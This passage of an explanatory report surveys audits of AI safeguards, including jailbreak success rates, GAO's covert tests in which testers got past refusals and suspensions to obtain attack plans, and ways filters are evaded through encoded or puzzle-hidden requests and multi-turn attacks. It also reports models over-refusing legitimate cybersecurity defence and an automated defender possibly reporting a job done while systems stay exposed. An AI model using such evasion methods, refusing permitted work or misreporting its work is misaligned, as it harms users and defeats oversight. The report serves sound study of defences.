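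The ranking also depends somewhat on the judges. One of the five confirmed only 20% of the suspected successes, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%, so an answer usually needed the votes of all four less strict judges to count as a success. Fable 5 did best under every voting rule, but if one or two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have done worst instead of Fable 5.1. The panel saw only answers that an earlier automatic check had flagged, so it couldn't catch successes that the check had missed. Franco read a small sample of the confirmed answers and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content.

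### Four covert tests

These audits provide little information about account suspensions, which can stop an attacker who would otherwise eventually get past the filters. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) encountered suspensions in spring 2026, when its testers covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a physical attack. GAO described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November.

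The prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. GAO's testers got around the safeguards every time with common techniques, and each platform produced a detailed plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

GAO used a more demanding standard of success than FAR.AI and Franco. It had people check complete plans, while FAR.AI and Franco counted answers that an automatic judge considered harmful, without testing whether they would work. The tests also show that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail to stop an attacker. A refusal or a suspended account delays the attacker, in this case by less than a day.

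Four tests can't show how often such attempts succeed. Even if these platforms were a random sample of assistants, four successes in four tests would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. They weren't, because GAO chose them for being among the most widely used. Its testers could also keep trying until they got a result. The tests can't rank the platforms either, because GAO labels them A to D in its results and they didn't all produce the same kind of plan.

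It is also unclear how much the assistants added. GAO says that the platforms put together existing information in hours, when the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group doing the same task without AI. GAO warns that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience, so a beginner might take much longer than its testers did.

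The tests also provide little evidence about the strongest classifiers, because the plans didn't involve biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the focus of Anthropic's best-documented system. All four companies have released new models since the spring, so the results are evidence about the platforms as they were then.

### Why the audits seem to disagree

The table compares the designs and results of the main audits.

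| Audit | Access | What counted as success | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, systems up to 2025 | Inside information from companies | A reusable bypass | Found in every system; 10 minutes for one and over 7 hours for another | The time comparison covers two unnamed systems |
| The institute, GPT-5.5 | Cooperation with OpenAI | One bypass for the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied | Found in 6 hours; worked on all of them | No check of the final safeguards |
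| The institute, GPT-5.6 | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and classifier labels | A reusable bypass for cyber requests | Found in every round, often within hours | More information than a real attacker has |
| Timm and colleagues | Ordinary programming interface | One fixed attack that works on three quarters of a domain | Many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | No adaptive attacks |
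| Franco | Ordinary programming interface | A single answer that four of five judges call harmful | 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 8.2% for Fable 5.1 | Different attacking models; one company |
| GAO | Covert use | A feasible attack plan, checked by people | Four out of four, each in under 12 hours | Four tests with different plans |

The audits appear to conflict most clearly on GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, while FAR.AI found none when it tested the model in the week of July 13, just after OpenAI published the system card. But the institute's experts could see how the safeguards reacted and adapt their attacks, whereas FAR.AI used fixed attacks and could not see those reactions. OpenAI had also worked on blocking the institute's jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI started. The two results are compatible if Sol resists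 common techniques but not a well-informed expert.

Franco's study compared adaptive search with fixed disguises, using the same models and requests. Adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 more than 100 times as often. That ratio might not apply to FAR.AI's combinations, because they were more varied than the fixed disguises.

FAR.AI and Franco counted different things when they tested Fable 5, which is why their results seem to conflict. FAR.AI looked for one attack that would work on most requests in a domain, and found none. Franco's adaptive search wrote new prompts for each request and got harmful answers to 5% of them. FAR.AI's result matters more for weapons projects, while Franco's matters more when a single answer can do harm, such as instructions for self-harm.

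Differences in subject and test date probably explain much of the remaining difference in results. GAO got attack plans from all four platforms, including Claude and ChatGPT, but it tested them months before Fable 5 appeared on the leaderboard and asked for a different kind of help. Results can vary widely by subject even for one model, as in Davies's example of five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other subjects.

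Small choices in test design can also affect the results. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single prompts with conversations of several turns on 15 models. With several turns, the attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, but it fell for three Amazon models. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in one version of Grok coincided with a drop of about 45 percentage points in the multi-turn rate. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why some rates rose and others fell.

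A common scale would make some of these findings easier to compare. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum to rate jailbreaks much as security specialists rate software flaws. The rating would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of requests it covers and how easy it is to use. It would distinguish a public trick that anyone can copy from a bypass that takes an expert seven hours to develop. But the scale would cover only jailbreaks that someone has found, so a system that nobody had tested seriously would have no rated jailbreaks.

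Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that the firm launched on December 1. The index combines four public tests with the firm's own test of common bypass techniques, and scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

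## Why filters miss what they are meant to catch

Many of the misses that auditors found have ordinary causes. Some requests look unlike anything in the filter's training data, and others use language that the model can interpret but the filter can't. Sometimes the harm lies in a whole conversation rather than in any one message, or the company never built a filter for the subject. Developers can reduce all of these problems, but doing so involves tradeoffs. Several researchers have also argued on mathematical grounds that no filter can be perfect.

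### Unfamiliar and ambiguous requests

A classifier works best on requests that resemble its training examples, which may be why the strongest guards in Young's test caught far fewer of the new prompts. More examples help when the wording is unfamiliar, but they help less when the request is ambiguous. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a question about how people break the encryption that banks use. A historian, a cryptography student and a thief could all ask it in the same words, and no amount of training data would reveal which of them was asking.

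Developers respond to unfamiliar attacks by searching for them and retraining the filter on what they find. OpenAI runs a 24-hour program to investigate and respond to new findings. This work takes a lot of staff and computing time, and the filter stays vulnerable until someone reports an attack and the company fixes the weakness. To handle ambiguous requests, the company instead has to learn more about the user. OpenAI therefore vets security specialists before giving them more permissive settings, and people it hasn't vetted may be refused when they ask the same legitimate questions.

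### Filters weaker than the model

A company runs its filter on every message, so the filter has to be fast and cheap to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than leading assistants. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters that must decide quickly after a shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length before it answers.

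Improving a model can make the whole system less safe if the company doesn't upgrade the monitor too. The AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't interpret.

Ball and colleagues measured this effect with two small guard models from 2024 and 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain form and 66% to 88% in disguised forms. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain form and 78% to 92% in disguised forms. These figures measure only how many prompts got past the guards. A disguise doesn't help the attacker if it also confuses the assistant, and the paper gives just two examples of the technique working on a leading commercial model.

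A company can use a stronger filter, but it must then pay to run it on every message. Sending only suspicious messages to a larger model costs less, but works only if the first filter detects them. If that filter flagged everything it couldn't interpret, it would also flag harmless messages in rare languages or unusual file formats. Activation classifiers are another option because they use the model's own processing of the text, but only the company that runs the model can add them.

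### Harm spread over several messages

A filter that checks each message separately can't detect a harmful project whose individual steps look innocent. Developers therefore give some filters more context. Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates the question and answer together, and OpenAI monitors more of the history of accounts it considers high-risk.

If a filter rereads the entire conversation whenever a message arrives, it reads n(n+1)/2 messages' worth of text over a conversation of n equally long messages. For 20 messages, that is 210, compared with 20 if it reads each message only once. Software can reduce this work by reusing earlier computations, but it has to store them.

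A company needs stored logs to connect a person's separate conversations, and even then it can't see what that person asks a competitor's assistant. Closer monitoring can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running agent tasks.

### Subjects without a filter

Some monitors cover only one category of misuse, such as biological weapons. In other categories, the model's own refusals may be the main protection. This would help explain why Davies found one model so much easier to jailbreak outside biology.

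A company that wants to cover another subject has to define what it forbids, collect examples and test the new filter. Each filter also adds false alarms. Ten independent filters that each block 0.5% of harmless requests would together block about 4.9%. False alarms are worst in subjects such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A company may therefore decide that a filter for a less dangerous subject would do more harm than good.

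### Limits on judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to doubt that a company could improve its filters until they made no mistakes. The first concerns computer programs, which language models write in large numbers. To judge a program by its meaning, a filter has to work out what the program will do. No procedure can do this correctly for every program, according to Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science.

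Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that performs a forbidden action, such as deleting the user's files, only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a filter would have to prove the conjecture to approve the program. No filter can settle every case of this kind, because it could then also predict whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

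Rice's theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite the long struggle to detect malicious software as evidence that the practical problem is hard too. Pérez-Acle examined programs with a time limit. A filter can check every such program, but for some of them a filter that is always right must spend almost the whole time limit, so it can't be much faster than running the program.

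Programs that defeat a fast check are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught all the known unsafe ones. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat seven fast checkers, all seven failed every time. Auditors see the same difference between fixed and adaptive tests of chatbots.

These results still allow a filter with no misses, as long as it is allowed to reject harmless programs. It could approve only programs in a simple form that it can verify. Operating systems use this approach for certain add-ons, rejecting any that a checker cannot prove safe. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments on very small simulated machines, a crude version of this rule never approved a forbidden machine, but it approved only 47.3% of the permitted ones among the largest machines tested.

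The second argument from Glukhov and colleagues applies even to text of limited length. It has three premises:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any code that the user specifies.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.
- The filter reads only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user knows.

For any sentence that the filter allows, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that sentence. To catch the encoded text, the filter would have to block the sentence, and the same reasoning applies to every other sentence. The filter must therefore block everything or allow everything.

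The argument is valid, but its standard is extreme because it forbids any text that could be a coded message. A filter that accepts a tiny risk can allow a soup recipe, since hardly anyone who asks for one has arranged a code with the model. Glukhov and colleagues also noted that the models of 2023 often failed to follow complicated instructions, although this objection has weakened as models have improved. The third premise is a more lasting weakness. A filter that reads both the request and the answer, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, may detect the instruction to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

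Third, Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. This applies to any filter that judges each text separately, whether it looks for meanings or fixed patterns. However, the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters, and a user who can put them in the right order already knows the forbidden text. Smaller pieces require more knowledge from the user, so this approach probably helps experts more than beginners.

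The paper recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who can use a system and monitoring what they do. It also considers allowing only approved questions and answers, which would be much safer but would turn the assistant into a large lookup table.

### A theorem about weak filters

Ball and colleagues proved a theorem based on the difference in computing power between filter and model. It uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a chosen amount of computation, and running more machines in parallel doesn't speed it up. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, though cryptographers have proposed several designs.

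The theorem covers input filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its weights. It shows that, for some models, an attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle, inside a message that no such filter can distinguish from an ordinary one. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, but the model does, and it then carries out the request.

The puzzle determines how much faster the model has to be. If opening it takes t steps, the proof typically covers filters limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. For a puzzle of a million steps, that limit is about 250,000 steps if ε is 0.9, but only 1,000 if ε is 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover all filters that are somewhat smaller than their models.

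It also doesn't apply to every model, because the proof constructs a special one that looks for these puzzles and opens them. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concedes that this behaviour may be contrived. The researchers reply that an outside filter has to work whatever is inside the model, and that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

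Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a simpler attack inspired by this work obtained forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The article attributes the attack's success to filters that were too weak to decode the hidden requests, whereas Ball and colleagues say the attack defeats safety mechanisms inside the models. The attack is good evidence that hidden requests can work on real products, but weaker evidence for the theorem's claim about outside filters.

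The paper's second theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. It assumes a model that conceals harmful content and a type of harm that nobody can recognise quickly. The paper's example of hard-to-assess harm is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. The researchers agree that building an output filter is simple where harm is easy to recognise. Undisguised weapons instructions are probably closer to that case.

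Ball and colleagues prove that filters outside the model fail in the worst case. Their theorems don't establish a rule as precise as their conclusion that companies must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. Anthropic's activation-based design needs little compute and, though imperfect, shows that a filter can be useful without matching the model's computing power.

### An argument from Gödel

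Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The argument draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker that has to prove statements about prompts, and argues that for any such checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that it can't prove.

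This doesn't establish the conclusion because the unprovable statement is about program length, not harm. The statement is that every program that can produce a particular prompt is longer than a certain number of bits. A filter can block the prompt without proving anything about that length. A second theorem, for prompts of limited length, uses the same kind of statement and has the same problem.

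Vassilev also shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. But one rule can cover an infinite set. For example, a filter that blocks every message containing a certain word catches infinitely many messages and misses none that contain it. A filter that blocks all messages has no bypass, although nobody would use it. Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of every useful filter, but the ambiguity of language is a better reason to believe it than Gödel's theorem.

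### How hard a bypass is to find

Even a sound proof that a bypass exists doesn't show how long it would take to find. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and that updating the guardrails can disable bypasses that used to work. In a June 2026 statement about the proof, NIST recommended constant red-teaming, regular updates and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new bypass require more resources than attackers have.

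The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours in the AI Security Institute's comparison suggests that some filters have moved in that direction. Both systems had a universal jailbreak, so a theorem about whether bypasses exist would apply equally to both, but the second system protected its developer much better against casual misuse.

Seven hours is still a low barrier for a determined group. Vassilev compares the goal with conventional software, where finding and using an unknown flaw has often required a state's resources. The effort needed could also fall again if better automated tools reduce the skilled human work the search requires.

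## Harmless requests that filters block

A company can make bypasses harder to find by blocking more requests, but some of the extra requests will be harmless. How many depends partly on the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a request. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, on machine-generated statements about minority groups. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its scores separated the two fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate speech but also flagged more harmless statements.

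Moving a filter's threshold helps less with ambiguous requests, such as questions that both attackers and defenders ask about malicious software. Companies also block some requests they believe are harmless, as Anthropic does with its safety margin.

### Easy and difficult harmless prompts

A measured false alarm rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester chose. Unit 42 took its 1,000 harmless prompts from collections of photography prompts, factual questions, mathematics problems and Python code, and added some that used alarming words innocently, such as a question about the term "kill switch". On two of the cloud platforms it tested, the input filters blocked only a few harmless prompts, all of them requests to review code. The strictest platform blocked 25 such requests. A business that mainly reviews code could therefore see a much higher false alarm rate than the overall one.

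Hartmann and colleagues used more difficult material. In 2024 they sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, which websites use to screen what people post. The texts came from four research collections of hateful and harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged.

| Service | Long comments | Short posts | Posts with implied stereotypes | Machine-generated statements |
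|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Every service did worst on the short posts, where insults and swear words often contributed to false alarms. OpenAI's false alarm rate ranged from 5.6% to 41.1%. Chang and colleagues later measured a rate of 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation on 1,000 harmless prompts. A service's false alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the test set.

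Some of the text counted as false alarms may have been hateful. Two of the researchers reread a sample from the short posts and machine-generated statements. They judged 2% to 13% of each service's false alarms to be hateful and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

Measuring refusals on real traffic avoids the problem of choosing test prompts, but it can make a filter look better than it is. Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. Most of the traffic probably had nothing to do with dangerous science, so a chemist could be refused far more often than that.

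### Names of groups and dialects

Hate speech filters often treat the name of a group as evidence of hatred, partly because of their training data. In one collection of short posts, 85% of the sentences that contained certain neutral words for minority groups were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such examples may associate the words themselves with hate.

Hartmann and colleagues tested for this by replacing words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The minority terms usually received higher hate scores. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service. But terms for Latin American people often scored lower than the word "white".

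Because the services relied on group names, they also often missed hatred that used stereotypes or coded language without naming its target. Yet they flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or using reclaimed slurs about themselves.

A user's dialect may also make a filter more likely to block a harmless request. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated text in African American English as more toxic than text in standard American English. The average difference was small, and the models were labelling text for research, not filtering it. But guard models are also language models that label text, so they could have the same bias.

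Hate speech classifiers can be accurate overall and still treat target groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined four that each scored above 95% on HateCheck, a standard test of hate speech detection, and found that they required different amounts of evidence for different groups.

### Seven filters on sentences from the web

Developers use pretraining filters to remove unwanted web text from training data, so a model never learns from harmless text that these filters flag by mistake. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these filters with three guard models. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two were classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The guard models were Llama Guard 3 8B, Qwen3Guard 8B and MD-Judge, an academic model. The study ran all seven on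 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.60, but Llama Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The list of sexual terms agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more closely than Llama Guard did, at about 0.50. The other three filters agreed only weakly with all the guard models.

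The next table shows how often four of the systems flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Western Europeans | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
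| Qwen3Guard 8B | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag sentences about marginalised groups too often, but their results are more mixed. The slur list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people, and the two classifiers showed little difference. Llama Guard and MD-Judge also flagged sentences about non-binary people slightly less often than sentences about men.

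The high rates are also hard to interpret. This part of the audit used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so it can't show how often the systems flag ordinary sentences about these groups. Almost all the sentences about Central Americans contained a listed sexual term, so the guard models may have been reacting to sexual content and not to the group. The audit can't show whether the group names caused the flags, because it didn't swap them as Hartmann and colleagues did.

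The team also ran the guard models on 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. Each guard model labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (about 1.5% to 4.2%) unsafe. Llama Guard's labels were mostly for intellectual property and private information, which the filters weren't designed to detect. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and political topics. But MD-Judge also flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning to a group, a kind of harm that three of the four filters were supposed to catch. Some of these labels may have been false alarms.

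Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The team had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures aren't false alarm rates. The students were also weighing the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it, not deciding whether a chatbot should answer a request.

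### When defence looks like attack

Harmless and harmful requests also share vocabulary in cybersecurity. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. These requests are a more realistic test than invented questions because they came from people doing permitted defensive work under pressure. The study measured refusals by three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), not blocks by a separate filter.

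The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused some of the most important work, securing systems against attack (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%). They refused none of the requests to analyse logs.

The assistants refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they contained different requests from the competition, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks. The words alone were poor predictors of refusal. A statistical model that used the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals much better, which suggests that the assistants had learned a broad idea of what an attack sounds like.

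Stating that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. A model has no way to verify such a claim, and attackers make it too. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both a claim of authorisation and an alarming word, but the published percentages imply only about ten such requests.

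### Fable 5's wide margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than it had given any earlier model.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that can be used for attack or defence. High-risk work includes penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, is often allowed, but much of it falls within the classifiers' safety margin and may be blocked. The last category is harmless work, such as debugging and writing secure code, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

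These categories affect what counts as a false alarm. When the classifier blocks a penetration tester who has a client's permission, the tester loses legitimate help, but the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. A test based on Anthropic's rules would count the block as correct.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity, and it includes correct blocks. It also doesn't show how the interruptions were spread across users. If security specialists accounted for 2% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt all of those sessions while the overall figure stayed below 5%.

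*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The gap is only a rough measure of the quality users lose through rerouting, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

Defenders complained soon after the launch. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche said that a request for secure code, which is harmless under Anthropic's own categories, could send the user to the weaker model. Suiche thought the system was reacting to keywords, but a classifier that has learned to associate a whole subject with danger could look the same to a user.

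In late June, Anthropic introduced a new classifier in response to a reported bypass and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Entrepreneur Joseph Perla later said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology-related rerouting to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less than people asking about their own health.

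Axios reports that some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The drop could come from a more accurate classifier, a more permissive one, or both. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded slightly more often against Fable 5.1 in Franco's audit, which would fit a more permissive filter, but the change of attacking model could also explain the increase.

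### Verified access

Companies can also check who the user is and relax the filter for people they trust. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, to selected organisations. TechCrunch reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had given hundreds of organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos models. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's equivalent for security specialists is Daybreak Blue.

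Verification gives the company evidence that a chat message can't. But it helps only those who apply and get approved. A student, an independent researcher or a small company dealing with its first break-in may have neither the credentials nor the time. Anthropic says it will keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

### Is the margin worth its cost?

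Anthropic's main argument is that a false alarm usually means a somewhat weaker answer, while a miss could help someone carry out a serious attack. The wide margin also made an earlier release possible and provides a buffer, because a bypass that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic considers the bypasses reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind.

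Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. Criminals can use models without safeguards, while employees often have to use tools their organisation has approved. During an attack, a defender may not have time to reword a request. An automated defence system may be unable to reword it, and could leave a computer exposed while reporting that the job is finished.

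This argument depends on how good the attackers' alternatives are. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that one group matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models. If attackers can do the same, blocking them on Fable achieves little. Defenders could also use those cheaper models, but only if their employers allow it and they have the skill to set them up. If Fable is much better than the alternatives, blocking provides more protection but also deprives unverified defenders of more help.

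Government pressure could make companies even more cautious. Security experts warned in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that companies might remove abilities defenders already use if they fear punishment for models that can find software flaws. Verified access wouldn't help then, because the model would no longer have those abilities.

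## How training data comes out in a model's answers

Some filters are meant to block text copied from the training data rather than harmful content. To measure how much text is at risk, researchers have to find out what a model has memorized and how much of that a user could realistically obtain.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) compares a model's choice of the next token in a memorized passage to a roll of a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time.

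A model is likely to reproduce a long passage intact only if it gives each correct token a very high probability, because these probabilities multiply. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the model has about a 61% chance of getting 50 in a row right. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and at 50% it is less than one in a quadrillion.

Even the people who build a model usually can't say which weights hold a memorized passage. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed picture that has lost detail. Lemley and Cooper think this is only partly right, because models store some passages almost exactly.

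### Why models memorize some texts

Repetition in the training data and model size have the best-documented effects on how much of that data a model reproduces. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues studied GPT-Neo, a family of four open models whose training data is public. They gave each model the beginnings of passages from that data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

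A model with ten times as many weights reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The share reproduced also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 10 copies to 100 had about the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000. Models did reproduce passages that occurred only a few times, but rarely. Removing duplicates from training data therefore reduces memorization without eliminating it.

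The largest model also completed more of the passages when the request included more of the original text, rising from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450. Some memorized text is therefore unlikely to appear in ordinary use, and an auditor who doesn't already have the text may never find it.

Carlini and colleagues chose many passages that had a large number of copies in the training data, so these percentages don't describe the data as a whole. The team separately estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

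Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, so most of GPT-Neo's advantage must have come from memorization.

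*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirmed the effects of model size and repetition and added a third factor, the structural complexity of the text. Among passages with few copies in the training data, models of every size were less likely to memorize the complex ones. Among passages with many copies, this effect weakened in large models and slightly reversed in small ones.

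The type of model may also affect how much training data leaks. Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave both types the same task of completing personal information from the training data, and the diffusion models leaked substantially less of it. The diffusion models reproduced more training text when they filled in fewer blanks per round, which made them work more like left-to-right models.

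### The 50-token test

In the standard test, the tester shows the model the first 50 tokens (roughly 37 words of English prose) of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. The passage counts as extracted if the model produces the other 50 tokens exactly. Developers often publish the result when they release a model.

A match between a model's output and its training data has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, looked for overlaps between older training data and news articles that journalists wrote later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they set the minimum at 50 to be safe.

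In the usual version of the test, the model always picks its most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss memorized text. In one example, a model got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so the rest of its answer diverged from the passage and the test did not count the passage as memorized. If the model had chosen tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many products do, it would have produced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

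Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. Suppose a model produces the passage with probability q on each try. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is 1−(1−q)^n, the same formula that applies to repeated attempts against a filter. To reach a target probability p, the number of tries has to satisfy:

n ≥ log(1−p) / log(1−q)

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a training passage in one try, it needs 230 independent tries to have a 90% chance of reproducing it at least once. A passage with a 16.2% chance per try needs 14 tries, and one with a 0.1% chance needs 2,302.

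A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q without running all those tries. The tester passes the text through the model once and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations, and the predicted and observed results agreed. Outsiders usually can't use it on commercial assistants, because providers rarely reveal these probabilities.

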